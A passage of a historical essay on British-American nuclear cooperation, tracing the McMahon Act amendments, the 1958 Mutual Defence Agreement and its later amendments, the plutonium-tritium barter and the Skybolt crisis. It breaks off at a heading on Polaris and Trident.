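Other cases kept attention on the issue. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist from Harwell, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950, and Donald Maclean defected in 1951. Maclean had handled atomic matters at the British embassy until 1948. He was one of the six officials who drafted the modus vivendi, and he told the Americans of the British weapons project. He was spying for Moscow throughout, so the Soviet government was well placed to learn of uranium allocations that most members of Congress and Parliament did not know about.

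Britain tightened its security checks on officials partly to reassure Washington, according to Holmes's *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (2016). Churchill, prime minister again from October 1951, still hoped to shame the Truman administration into giving Britain "a reasonable share" of what had come from British initiative. He visited Washington in January 1952 but achieved nothing tangible.

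### What Congress reopened in 1951 and 1954

In October 1951 Congress amended the McMahon Act for the first time to allow some exchange of restricted data. The Atomic Energy Commission could now give another country information on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, but not on designing or making weapons. Before any exchange, the commission had to judge that the other country's security was adequate, and the president had to find in writing that the arrangement would substantially promote American defence. The joint committee then had 30 days to examine it.

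On paper the amendment covered much of what Attlee had asked for in 1946, including plutonium plants, but Britain gained little from it. Its test of adequate security came five months after Maclean's defection, and by then British engineers had already built their own plutonium reactors. Automatic Ballpoint's *Underground Testing*, a blog essay that draws on the historians Simon Ball and John Baylis, describes the amendment as mostly symbolic and more useful to the United States than to Britain.

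Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, thought the 1946 Act treated allies unreasonably. His adviser on atomic affairs, Lewis Strauss, was consistently less willing to share. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 Act and went further than the amendment.

The United States could now make agreements for civil cooperation with other countries that covered reactor technology and the supply of nuclear fuel, so American companies could take part in foreign atomic power programmes that the 1946 Act had closed to them. The new Act also allowed limited military cooperation. The Defense Department could give allies the restricted data they needed to make defence plans, to train people to use atomic weapons or defend against them, and to assess what an enemy could do. That might include a weapon's size, weight, shape, yield, effects and delivery systems, provided the data revealed nothing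 important about the design or manufacture of its nuclear parts.

Britain signed two atomic agreements with the United States on 15 June 1955, one civil and one military. The military agreement gave the British enough information to plan for the use of American bombs and fit them to aircraft, but not to make them. Britain still had to rely on its own designers for its warheads.

### The cooperation that continued

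On 5 March 1946, while the Combined Policy Committee was heading for deadlock, British and American officials signed a secret agreement on signals intelligence, the interception and decoding of foreign communications. It later became known as the UKUSA Agreement. Each side agreed to give the other what it collected, along with its work on codes and translations. Exchange was the default and each side was to keep exceptions to a minimum, whereas the McMahon Act made withholding the default.

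The exchange was working within months. In January 1947 an American officer reported to USCIB, the board that oversaw American signals intelligence, that Canada was getting some of the results of American work through British sources and could conceivably get all of them that way. The British also shared other kinds of intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Committee's *Passing of Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (1947) records an agreement to send suitable reports to the Americans through the British military mission in Washington.

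Cooperation on detecting nuclear tests was less continuous than some accounts suggest. According to Automatic Ballpoint, joint monitoring carried on after the McMahon Act, but the committee's minutes show that the work agreed in January 1948 had not started by July. It was running by September 1949. After an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, the Royal Air Force also collected samples, and British scientists helped confirm what they meant.

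Air force officers also kept up their wartime contacts. In 1946 the head of the Royal Air Force, Sir Arthur Tedder, agreed with his American counterpart, Carl Spaatz, to prepare at least two British bases for handling atomic bombs. Tedder could prepare the runways and loading pits, at least, without receiving any restricted data.

### Why intelligence sharing survived

The simplest explanation is legal. Congress wrote a law on atomic energy in 1946 because the bomb was public knowledge and someone had to run the factories. Codebreaking was still secret and already had organisations to run it, so no comparable bill came up. When Congress did legislate on codebreaking secrets, in May 1950, it made unauthorised disclosure a crime but let the president and the agencies he designated decide who was authorised, which could include allies. Secrecy therefore left the atomic promises unprotected,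 because Congress legislated without knowing about them, but it helped keep Congress from interfering with the intelligence agreement.

Secrecy does not explain why American officials wanted the exchange, though. Signals intelligence loses its value quickly and codes change, so each side needed a constant supply of new material. Britain had skilled codebreakers and listening stations in places where the United States had none, but American officials in 1946 believed that Britain had little left to teach them about making bombs. Cooperation also continued on uranium, the one atomic field where the Americans depended on Britain.

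Spy scandals alone did not end sharing. The State Department's *Political and economic relations, January–May* lists the two governments' papers on exchanging classified military information, which date from 27 January 1950, the day Fuchs signed his confession. Signals cooperation also continued after Maclean's defection. The scandals did the most damage where a statute already barred exchange, because supporters of sharing then had to persuade Congress to act.

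### How complete was the cutoff?

Holmes writes that the nuclear relationship "did not exist in any meaningful way" for nearly 15 years. Automatic Ballpoint argues that it continued in secret, and that the McMahon Act barely delayed the collaboration that followed.

The second view rests mainly on bases, officers' friendships and intelligence, which mostly show cooperation in fields that the Act did not touch. They also gave Britain less than the warm relations suggest. Brown notes that the British knew nothing of the American plan for an air war against the Soviet Union, although the bombers would have flown from British airfields and British cities would have been targets for retaliation. The US Air Force decided to share some of its targets only in 1956.

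Holmes's phrase is too strong if it covers uranium and the nine areas of exchange, but it is close to right for bomb design and large plants, which Britain wanted most. The best evidence is that Britain had to build its own plutonium reactors and design for itself the bomb it tested in 1952, at a time when it could barely pay for its conventional forces. Some of its designers had worked at Los Alamos, and what they remembered probably helped the project more than anything the Americans sent after 1946.

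## Access regained through capability: the road to the 1958 agreement

The bomb these designers built exploded on 3 October 1952 in the hull of HMS *Plym*, an old frigate moored off the Monte Bello Islands in Western Australia. Its yield was equivalent to about 25,000 tons of TNT. The test made Britain the third nuclear power but did not persuade Congress to share weapon designs. Congress agreed to that only in July 1958, by which time Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

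### The hydrogen bomb tests

A month after the British test, the United States set off a thermonuclear explosion at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953. An atomic bomb no longer put Britain in the first rank. In July 1954 Churchill recommended building a hydrogen bomb, because he thought Britain needed the latest nuclear weapons to keep its influence as a world power. Brown adds that London was also nervous about the United States, which had announced a policy of massive retaliation. British ministers feared a war in which Soviet bombs would fall on British cities, and a hydrogen bomb seemed the only way to restrain the Americans while deterring the Soviet Union.

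A hydrogen bomb splits heavy atoms, as an atomic bomb does, but it also fuses light ones, which takes enormous heat and pressure. In the two-stage design the Americans had adopted, a fission bomb goes off first, and its radiation reaches a separate capsule of fusion fuel before the blast does, squeezing the fuel until it fuses. Weapon designers call this radiation implosion. They can also put a little fusion fuel inside an ordinary fission bomb, where it releases extra neutrons that split more of the uranium or plutonium. This technique, called boosting, makes a fission bomb more powerful or lighter without turning it into a true hydrogen bomb.

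Britain tested its designs over the Pacific in a series code-named Grapple. The yields below are the usual published figures, rounded.

| Test | Date | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grapple 1 | 15 May 1957 | 300 kilotons | Two-stage design, far short of the intended megaton |
| Grapple 2 | 31 May 1957 | 720 kilotons | Very large fission bomb with some fusion fuel, also short of a megaton |
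| Grapple 3 | 19 June 1957 | 200 kilotons | Revised two-stage design, weaker than the first |
| Grapple X | 8 November 1957 | 1.8 megatons | Two-stage design, well above the predicted megaton |
| Grapple Y | 28 April 1958 | About 3 megatons | The largest British test |
| Grapple Z | 22 August to 23 September 1958 | 24 kilotons, 1 megaton, 800 kilotons and 25 kilotons | Four tests of lighter designs |

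British newspapers reported the tests of May and June 1957 as hydrogen bomb tests, but the designers did not make the two-stage principle work properly until 8 November. Two weeks earlier, Eisenhower had promised to ask Congress to change the law.

### From Suez to Sputnik

Relations had been improving slowly before they collapsed. In the summer of 1956 the US Air Force agreed to share some of its targets with the Royal Air Force, whose new V-bombers were entering service with a few atomic bombs. The two governments had also tentatively agreed to station American Thor missiles in Britain.

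In late October Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. Eisenhower opposed the attack, and his government refused to support the pound until the British agreed to withdraw. The Soviet leadership hinted at nuclear retaliation against Britain and France. Within a few days Britain discovered that its ally might not back it and that its small nuclear force did not stop a superpower from threatening it.

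Brown writes that the Thor negotiations stopped during the crisis, while Holmes writes that military negotiations continued despite it and calls the link between the two air forces a lifeline. Both can be right, because officers could go on discussing bombers and targets while their governments were too angry to settle where to put missiles. Any break was short. Anthony Eden resigned as prime minister in January 1957, and his successor, Harold Macmillan, who had worked with Eisenhower during the war, met him in Bermuda in March. Their *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Following the Bermuda Conference* (1957) describes talks held with the frankness "permitted to old friends", and Eisenhower agreed in principle to supply guided missiles.

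On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A rocket that could do this could probably also carry a warhead to the United States. Eisenhower was already struggling with failed disarmament talks at the United Nations. Macmillan wrote to him, "What are we going to do about these Russians?", and suggested that it was time to pool their efforts. When Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, passed through London, the British put their case to him.

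Macmillan was in Washington by 23 October. The next day he and Eisenhower set up two study groups. Strauss and Sir Edwin Plowden, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, led the one on nuclear cooperation, and senior defence officials led the one on missiles and defence. On the 25th the two leaders issued the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (1957), which called national self-sufficiency "out of date". In it Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act as far as was "necessary and desirable" for close collaboration between scientists. Macmillan called the full exchange of nuclear technology "the great prize".

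This promise was as loosely worded as the memorandum Truman signed in 1945, but it was safer for Britain in two ways. Eisenhower made it in public, so Congress knew about it from the start. He also promised only to ask for a new law, which he could do on his own authority, whereas Truman had endorsed "full and effective cooperation" and then signed an Act that forbade most of it.

Congress could still have refused. The *New York Times* said the administration expected a "stiff battle" and had decided to fight it "with the indirect assistance of the Soviet sputnik", according to a press report published the week after the declaration and held in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The *Times* also noted that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had previously been reluctant to share weapon secrets.

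The committee's bill took until the following June. When Macmillan returned to Washington that month, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told him that the amendments were satisfactory "though not quite what we had wanted", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In the public part of the record, Dulles did not say what was missing. He also explained that, because time was short, British and American experts had begun talks before the bill became law. Macmillan said it was a relief to come to a subject on which the two countries were making progress, and thanked Strauss for his help.

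### What Congress changed in July 1958

Eisenhower signed the amendments on 2 July 1958. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976) gives the text. The most important passage let the president exchange weapon design data with another country if the exchange was "necessary to improve its atomic weapon design, development, or fabrication capability" and the country had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

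The second condition, the substantial progress test, excluded every ally except Britain, because in July 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded a nuclear weapon. Congress named no country and did not define substantial progress. The Act does not mention hydrogen bombs, a number of tests or a date, so an ally that later built a bomb could not be sure how much more it had to do to qualify.

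The first condition also implies that the recipient already has a weapon capability, since only an existing capability can be improved. Congress set almost the opposite condition for allies without one, which could receive certain non-nuclear parts of weapon systems only if the transfer would not "contribute significantly" to their ability to make atomic weapons.

| What the president could share | Condition about the ally's own weapons |
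|---|---|
| Data for defence plans, training, judging an enemy's capability and fitting weapons to aircraft or missiles | None |
| Military reactors, such as those for submarines, with their fuel and design data | None |
| Non-nuclear parts of weapon systems | The transfer must not help the ally much towards making weapons |
| Non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves | Substantial progress |
| Weapon design data, and nuclear material for weapons | Substantial progress, and the transfer must be necessary to improve the ally's capability |

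Other allies did gain from the new law. Congress also removed a 1954 rule against sharing anything that would reveal important information about the design of a weapon's nuclear parts, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* and neighbouring sections. Data shared for planning and training could now include design information if an ally needed it. Within about a year the United States had signed narrower agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey.

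Every kind of sharing in the table also depended on conditions unrelated to capability. The president had to find that the sharing would promote the common defence and would not create an unreasonable risk. The ally had to be making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security" under an international arrangement. It also had to guarantee its security standards and promise not to pass on what it received to unauthorised people or beyond its own jurisdiction. Britain therefore could not use American designs to help France or a Commonwealth country, which continued the Quebec Agreement's rule on third parties in a stronger form.

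Congress could still veto a military agreement, which had to wait before the Joint Committee for 60 days of session. During that time both houses could block it by concurrent resolution, which needed only simple majorities and no presidential signature. Agreements face a similar wait before other committees today, but blocking one now takes a joint resolution, which goes to the president for signature. In 1946 Congress had barred exchange until it voted to allow it, whereas the 1958 law let exchange go ahead unless Congress voted against it.

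Congress also appears to have written the amendments with Britain in mind. They cut the wait from 60 days to 30 during the Eighty-fifth Congress, which was then sitting. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department recommended the agreement with Britain to Eisenhower on 3 July, the day after the amendments became law. In *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom for Cooperation*, Eisenhower approved it, authorised the secretary of state to sign, and said he would then send it to Congress. Dulles and the British representative signed the Mutual Defence Agreement (MDA) the same day, and it took effect on 4 August. Congress adjourned on 24 August, so a 60-day wait would have delayed the agreement until the following year.

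### When the weapon designers met

The first meeting under the agreement took place in Washington from 25 to 27 August 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958) gives the American account, though the released version has deletions.

The Americans handed over a written report and added detail in person. They covered the weapons they had in production or would soon produce, including each one's size, weight, shape, yield, amount of nuclear material and vulnerability, and how it was kept from exploding by accident. The British gave similar information about their own weapons and said which ones they meant to develop. When the agenda was finished, they described two small fission devices, one already tested and the other soon to be, which the Americans found "rather sophisticated". These were probably the two small Grapple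 Z devices that Britain exploded on 22 August, three days before the meeting, and 23 September.

The commission reported that Britain had "an advanced state of weapon research and development" in both fission and thermonuclear weapons. It also thought some British advances would probably be useful to the United States.

The second meeting, in Albuquerque, New Mexico, on 15 to 17 September, went much further. The Americans provided blueprints, material specifications and the supporting theory and test results for several warheads, among them the Mark 28 hydrogen bomb and the XW-47, which they were developing for the Polaris submarine missile. They also shared work on two weapons at an earlier stage. In return the British supplied similar information on:

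- a high-yield fission bomb, already in the British stockpile
- a hydrogen bomb weighing 2,200 pounds
- a planned hydrogen bomb weighing 1,500 pounds
- a small device whose description the censors have cut
- two boosted fission designs
- a proposed device for a six-inch gun.

The commission then put British knowledge of two-stage radiation implosion, the central idea, at about the American level of 1954 or 1955, which left Britain about three or four years behind. On another subject, which the censors have deleted, it judged the British about equal to the Americans of 1956 or somewhat better. Britain was close to level on some details. It lacked one American type of initiator, the part that supplies neutrons to start the chain reaction, but was developing a source outside the bomb to do the same job. It had also come up with something in high explosives that the commission thought worth recording.

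The commission did not want to produce any British weapon, but several British developments held "a great deal of interest". The British therefore benefited more. They gained complete designs for weapons that the United States was making or about to make, while American designers gained ideas and a check on their own thinking.

The commission was writing for the same committee that had insisted on the substantial progress requirement, so it had a reason to present the British as well qualified. But it did not praise them on everything, and its comparison with American work of 1954 and 1955 is specific enough to be credible. Britain had already formally met the requirement before any of these meetings. Eisenhower approved the agreement in July, when American officials could judge British progress only from the weapons tests, intelligence and what the British had told them.

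In 1958 the two sides disclosed in stages. They exchanged outlines in August and, having seen that the other had something to offer, moved on to blueprints three weeks later. Each could see what it received before revealing more, whereas in 1940 Britain had disclosed first and hoped for a return. Staged disclosure works much better when both sides have something to show.

In September, at British invitation, two Los Alamos scientists watched one of the large explosions in Britain's Grapple Z test series and received details of how the British measured it. The series ended on 23 September. The Americans invited British observers to their Nevada tests in early October, and two further meetings that month dealt with test instruments and intelligence on Soviet nuclear weapons. The timing was tight because Eisenhower had announced on 22 August that he would suspend American tests, and talks on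 a test ban were due to open in Geneva on 31 October.

### Did capability restore access?

The 1958 US law seems to set a simple rule that a country regains access by building the technology itself. Macmillan's government had good reason to believe this. Britain was the only ally that qualified, because it had built fission bombs, and its hydrogen bomb gave its weapon designers much more to exchange with the Americans.

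The dates fit the capability explanation less well. Britain had the atomic bomb in 1952 but received no help with weapon design for almost six years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the agreement of 1955 gave it information about the size and weight of American bombs but not how they worked. If a working weapon were enough, Britain should have regained access much earlier. The hydrogen bomb does not settle the question either, because Eisenhower promised to seek a change in the law before Britain had a successful two-stage test. He may have thought the British tests of May and June 1957 were more successful than they were, or he may have cared more about the Soviet threat than about what Britain could offer.

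Sputnik is the strongest rival explanation for the timing. The *New York Times* report says it emboldened the administration, and Macmillan proposed pooling resources within days of the launch. But Sputnik frightened every NATO government and does not explain why Congress let only one of them have weapon designs. U.S. officials had also wanted to share more before the launch. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* includes a National Security Council policy on telling allies more about atomic weapons. Its aims included better military planning, continued help in obtaining uranium, and encouraging allies to stand with the United States in a crisis, giving the United States "greater freedom of action" to use the bomb. Sputnik probably made Congress willing to pass a policy that officials already favoured.

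Eisenhower's own opinion also mattered. He had thought since early in his presidency that the 1946 Act restricted NATO allies unreasonably, whereas Truman had refused Britain's main request before any law required him to. A president who agreed with Truman would probably not have made the promise of October 1957. But Eisenhower's opinion was not enough by itself, since he held the same view in 1954, when Congress gave him only a modest change, partly because Strauss was more cautious. His view also applied to allies in general, and the declaration refers to scientists from Britain, the United States "and other friendly countries". In the law that followed, Congress, or officials who knew what Congress would accept, narrowed the offer to Britain by allowing weapon designs to go only to countries that had made progress of their own.

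The Americans also needed British territory. Thor could fly about 1,500 miles, so it could reach the Soviet Union from England but not from America, and the first American intercontinental missile did not enter service until 1959. The commission's report lists the Thor warhead among weapons first produced for the American stockpile in the summer of 1958. Hosting bombers and missiles clearly counted as a material contribution to mutual defence, which the law required. But Britain had hosted American bombers since 1948 without receiving atomic information in return. Basing missiles in Britain did not require sharing warhead designs either, because the warheads stayed in American custody and the other agreements of 1959 gave allies the training data they needed. The bases therefore help to explain why the United States wanted Britain as a close ally, but they explain much less about why it gave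 Britain blueprints.

The prospect of a test ban gave Eisenhower another motive. Britain had carried out far fewer tests than the United States, so a ban would have locked in its disadvantage. American data made a ban easier for Macmillan to accept. Helping Britain also did less harm because it already had the bomb, so sharing did not create a new nuclear power. This fits the declaration, in which the two leaders opposed the "indiscriminate spreading" of the capacity to make nuclear weapons. But the law gave other allies a reason to build a bomb, because only a country that had made progress alone could get help.

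France tested that incentive. It exploded its first atomic bomb, of about 70 kilotons, in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and had carried out four tests by April 1961. The president sent Congress a new agreement with France that September, but Congress heard that it was similar to those already made with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had a bomb. Congress quickly passed a law, which the president signed on 4 October, waiving part of the procedure so that the agreement could take effect at once. So members were willing to cooperate with France on plans and training, but its four tests had not gained it the kind of access Britain had.

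France might have failed the "substantial progress" test on technical grounds, since Congress had left the term undefined and France had no hydrogen bomb and much less experience than Britain had in 1958. But politics probably mattered more. General de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO's wartime command the next year, and wanted a nuclear force free of American influence. The president had to find that sharing would promote American defence, and he could decline to do so however good the French bomb was. Doubts about French security may also have played a part, although Britain had qualified despite having employed the Soviet spies Fuchs and Maclean.

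Britain also had years of personal ties with the Americans that France lacked. Some of its designers, including William Penney, who led the British bomb programme, had been at Los Alamos, so the Americans already knew how they worked. Capability made Britain eligible under the law and gave it knowledge to exchange, but the president chose to use the law because he wanted to help, and Congress was frightened enough to let him.

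## Durability and dependence under the Mutual Defence Agreement

The agreement Dulles signed in July 1958 is still in force, and British governments have come to plan their nuclear force around it. In 1987 the Ministry of Defence examined what the United States was obliged to provide and how easily it could stop, which the treaty sets out in part.

### What the articles commit each side to

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024) combines the treaty and all its amendments in one text. Under Article I each government "will" share information and transfer materials, but only under the conditions set by the 1958 American law. Each judges for itself whether sharing would be too risky, and both must be taking part in an international arrangement for their mutual defence. The treaty does not name the arrangement,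 but in practice it is NATO, so if either country left NATO, its lawyers would have to find another arrangement that met this condition.

Under Article II, the two governments decide together what information each needs for defence plans, training, judging an enemy's capabilities, fitting weapons to missiles or aircraft, and designing military reactors. If information would improve the other country's weapons, the government that holds it consults the recipient and then decides alone whether to share it. British officials can therefore ask for a particular American design, but the United States decides whether to provide it.

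In Article III of the original agreement, published by the UK Government as *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), the United States agreed to let a company sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant, with spare parts and ten years' supply of fuel. Britain accepted all liability for accidents once the plant had left the United States. The plant went into HMS *Dreadnought*, the Royal Navy's first nuclear submarine, and Britain built its later reactors itself. The article stayed in the treaty almost unchanged until 2024, some sixty years after the sale was completed.

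Article VII limits how either country may pass on what it receives. Britain may give American information or material to a third country only if the United States authorises it under American law, or has already given that country the same thing. Britain may also transfer American material it has mixed with its own, provided it keeps an equal amount. This is why the AUKUS plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines needed its own three-way agreement on naval propulsion. That agreement entered into force on 17 January 2025, according to ECU Libraries' treaty catalogue.

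### Who can end what

The two governments can end the treaty as a whole only by mutual agreement, but either can end Article II alone on one year's notice. Under the 1958 text, that notice could take effect only at the end of a fixed term, which was ten years at first and five years after that. The text reprinted in *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (Butler, 2004) no longer includes the fixed terms, so either government can now give notice at any time.

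Formal termination is not the only way to stop, however. The table gives the position for each thing Britain receives.

| What Britain receives | American commitment | How the United States could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Information for planning, training and fitting weapons to missiles | Share what both governments judge necessary | Disagree that it is necessary, or give a year's notice |
| Weapon design information | Share what the United States judges necessary to improve British weapons | Decide that no more is necessary, or give a year's notice |
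| Submarine reactors, parts and fuel | None, since it "may" sell on terms it accepts | Decline to sell |
| Warhead parts, enriched uranium and other materials | Transfer them in amounts and at times "as may be agreed" | Not agree an amount or a date |

The US Department of State's briefing paper *US/UK Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1979) called the agreement a cornerstone of relations with Britain and explained that it permitted transfers but did "not commit either party" to make them. The paper added, "We weigh each British request on its merits."

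In a 1987 minute transcribed in Nonproarchive's *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024), a senior British officer wrote that either country could end the Mutual Defence Agreement on one year's notice, and that it ran until 1994. In fact, the notice clause applies only to information, and the expiry date applied only to materials and equipment. But his conclusion was sound. He thought the terms were the best Britain could have obtained, and that nothing could guarantee them if an American administration decided that US interests were suffering.

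Two other clauses would limit what Britain could do about a cutoff. Each country cooperates "in accordance with its applicable laws", so if Congress passed another McMahon Act, American officials could argue that stopping cooperation did not breach the treaty. The two governments must also settle any disagreement by consulting each other, without a court or arbitrator. If the treaty ended, the help would stop, but Britain would still have to protect American information, use it only for the agreed purposes and keep it from third countries.

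### Article III bis and the 2024 amendment

The two governments added Article III bis in 1959 to cover transfers of materials and equipment. Under it the United States supplies non-nuclear parts of weapons, enriched uranium, and other material for weapons or military reactors, and Britain supplies material and equipment in return. Each country must use what it receives for the purpose for which it was supplied, but once material is mixed with the recipient's own, the recipient can use an equal amount for that purpose instead.

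Unlike the rest of the treaty, this article had an expiry date. In December 1979 the governments extended the article to the end of 1984, and after that they renewed it for ten years at a time. Each renewal went to Congress for review. If the governments had missed a deadline, or Congress had objected, the exchange of information would have continued, but the supply of American uranium and warhead parts would have lost its legal basis.

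On 25 July 2024, the two governments removed the expiry date from Article III bis. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) deletes the words "prior to December 31, 2024" wherever they appeared in that article. It also rewrites Article III to cover all naval vessels, not just submarines, and to let either country sell the other naval reactors, parts and fuel. Britain no longer has to indemnify the United States against accidents. Instead, each country gives up most claims against the other over what it receives.

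The two governments signed the amendment three weeks after Labour won the British general election, and it took effect on 14 November, nine days after Donald Trump won the American presidential election. In October a House of Lords committee had welcomed the expectation that the Americans would finish their part during the outgoing administration, according to the UK Parliament's *UK's nuclear deterrence capabilities examined by Lords Committee* (2024). This suggests that at least some people in London were thinking about what the next administration might do.

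The change means the article can no longer lapse because of a crowded congressional calendar or an unrelated dispute. It does not oblige the United States to supply anything, because the words "as may be agreed" remain. A president could still cut Britain off as easily as before 2024, but only by deciding to.

### Plutonium for tritium and uranium

Article III bis allowed a barter that ran from 1960 to 1979. According to the usual published figures, Britain sent the United States 5.37 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that weapon designers use for boosting.

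Readers can check the plutonium figure against *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, a UK Government account published in 2000. It traces all the plutonium that entered and left Aldermaston, where Britain makes the nuclear parts of its warheads, up to March 1999.

| Plutonium leaving Aldermaston | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Total recorded | 13.61 |
| To other British sites | 7.50 |
| To the United States, in separate transfers that are still classified | 0.47 |
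| Used up in weapons tests | 0.20 |
| Remainder, for the barter and waste | 5.44 |

The remainder is 0.07 tonnes more than the barter figure, a plausible amount for waste. In the barter, Britain sent the United States more plutonium than the 3.51 tonnes left in its own defence stockpile in 1999.

The barter suited both countries because each had plants that the other lacked or did not want to build. Britain had eight reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross that generated electricity and could also make plutonium for weapons. The United States had very large enrichment plants, while Britain had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in the early 1960s.

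The number of neutrons needed to make each material gives a rough idea of the exchange rate. A reactor uses one neutron to make an atom of either tritium or plutonium, but the plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much. So 6.7 kilograms of tritium took about as many neutrons as 530 kilograms of plutonium. If the two governments had valued the tritium that way, they would have exchanged the other 4.84 tonnes of plutonium for the uranium, at about 1.5 tonnes of uranium per tonne of plutonium. They may well have used quite different rates.

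The goods also differed greatly in how long they lasted. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while tritium's is about 12. About 8% of any tritium that reached Britain in 1979 was left by 2024. A country that relies on boosted warheads therefore has to make tritium, recycle it from old warheads or keep buying it. Britain made its own at Chapelcross, and by 1987 it had lent some to the United States, whose own production had fallen. The officer who wrote that year's minute noted that the loan was a tiny share of what the Americans needed. Chapelcross closed in 2004, leaving Britain to rely on stocks, recycling and purchases.

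### What has kept the agreement alive

Since 1958, American law has let the exchange go ahead unless Congress votes to stop it. Congress has never done so, although it had the chance at each renewal.

A treaty also needs less attention from leaders than a personal promise does. Presidents and prime ministers from Eisenhower and Macmillan to Nixon and Heath reached understandings, since published by the National Security Archive, on consulting each other before using nuclear weapons. The British routinely asked for these to be reaffirmed whenever either country changed its leader, which is not necessary for the MDA.

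Many people also work under the agreement. Government answers to the Labour MP Alan Simpson (Hansard, 2003) list twelve subjects that joint working groups had covered since 1997, including warhead physics, nuclear materials, computing and counter-terrorism. In 2002, 313 people from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment travelled to the United States under the agreement, and 485 visitors came to the Establishment, according to government figures collected in *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews, 2004). The British went to 25 places, including the three American weapons laboratories and an air force base in Florida. The wartime Quebec Agreement had worked best when it gave named officials regular business with each other, and the MDA does this for hundreds of specialists.

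These contacts make a cutoff awkward for American officials as well as British ones. The United States is developing the W93 warhead and Britain the Astraea. The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* quotes Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, describing the two programmes as "closely aligned". The contacts also give American laboratories a second opinion from the only other people allowed to see their designs in such detail.

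President Biden gave a broader reason in the White House's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024). He told Congress that it was in the American interest to help Britain keep a credible deterrent, partly because Britain commits its nuclear forces to NATO. American interest probably matters more than the law or the treaty, since both leave so much to the president. The 1987 minute supports this. Its author thought that the United States had never depended significantly on Britain in nuclear matters, and that no single British contribution could have served as a bargaining counter. If so, the agreement has survived mainly because successive presidents found it useful and not much of a burden.

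### The years when the exchange shrank

The best evidence on how far the treaty protected Britain comes from the 1960s. The minute records that when Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1971, the Americans withdrew support on everything except basic technology. The dates are imprecise, since lists of British tests include some in Nevada in 1964 and 1965 and then none until 1974. But the officer's ministry would have remembered the withdrawal well, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it in a secret paper.

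The Americans judged that Britain needed less information because it had no new designs to test. Article II allowed them to make that judgement, so neither side had broken the agreement, and it remained in force. Britain had permanently met the 1958 entry condition of substantial progress, but the flow of information afterwards depended on a judgement that American officials could revise at any time.

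Britain recovered its access by doing difficult work alone. In the 1970s it developed Chevaline, a secret project costing about £1 billion that added decoys and hardened warheads to help its missiles get past the defences around Moscow. According to the minute, finishing the Chevaline warhead without help, along with tests of advanced designs, gave Britain "the key to unlock" the nuclear side of the American Trident system. Nonproarchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) concludes that cooperation has fluctuated since 1958, despite the treaty's unbroken record.

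### Skybolt and Nassau

The MDA covers warheads and reactors but not the missiles that carry the warheads. This mattered in 1962, when the United States cancelled Skybolt, the missile Britain had planned to buy to deliver its warheads.

By 1960 Soviet air defences were making it doubtful that British V-bombers could reach their targets. Britain was developing its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, but it was expensive and took so long to fuel that a Soviet attack might destroy it on the ground. In March 1960 Eisenhower agreed to sell Britain Skybolt, an American missile that a bomber could launch about 1,000 miles from its target. Macmillan's government cancelled Blue Streak the following month. Macmillan also let American submarines carrying Polaris missiles use a base at Holy Loch in Scotland.

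Skybolt failed its first five flight tests and its cost kept rising. In late 1962 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, decided to cancel it. The United States already had Polaris and was building Minuteman, a missile launched from underground silos at home, so McNamara saw the cancellation as a sensible saving. The British had no other plan. Some of them suspected that Washington wanted to end their nuclear force, and a few American officials would have been glad to see it go, but the technical and financial case against Skybolt was strong enough to explain the decision.

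Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau from 18 to 21 December. Kennedy offered to continue developing Skybolt if Britain paid half the cost. Macmillan refused and asked for Polaris. He could point to Eisenhower's promise and to Holy Loch, and he warned that his government might fall and a more hostile one might replace it. Kennedy agreed to supply the missiles, and Britain was to build the submarines and warheads. Britain would assign the force to NATO, except when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

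Britain came out of the crisis with a better weapon than the one it had lost. It was lucky that an alternative existed, and that Kennedy thought humiliating the British government would be worse for him than annoying the State Department. The deal also hurt Britain in Europe. In January 1963 President de Gaulle vetoed Britain's application to join the European Economic Community, citing Nassau as evidence that Britain would always look to America first.

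Skybolt shows that a supplier can seriously harm its customer without wanting to. McNamara was cutting one weak programme out of several, but it was the only one Britain had.

### Polaris and Trident

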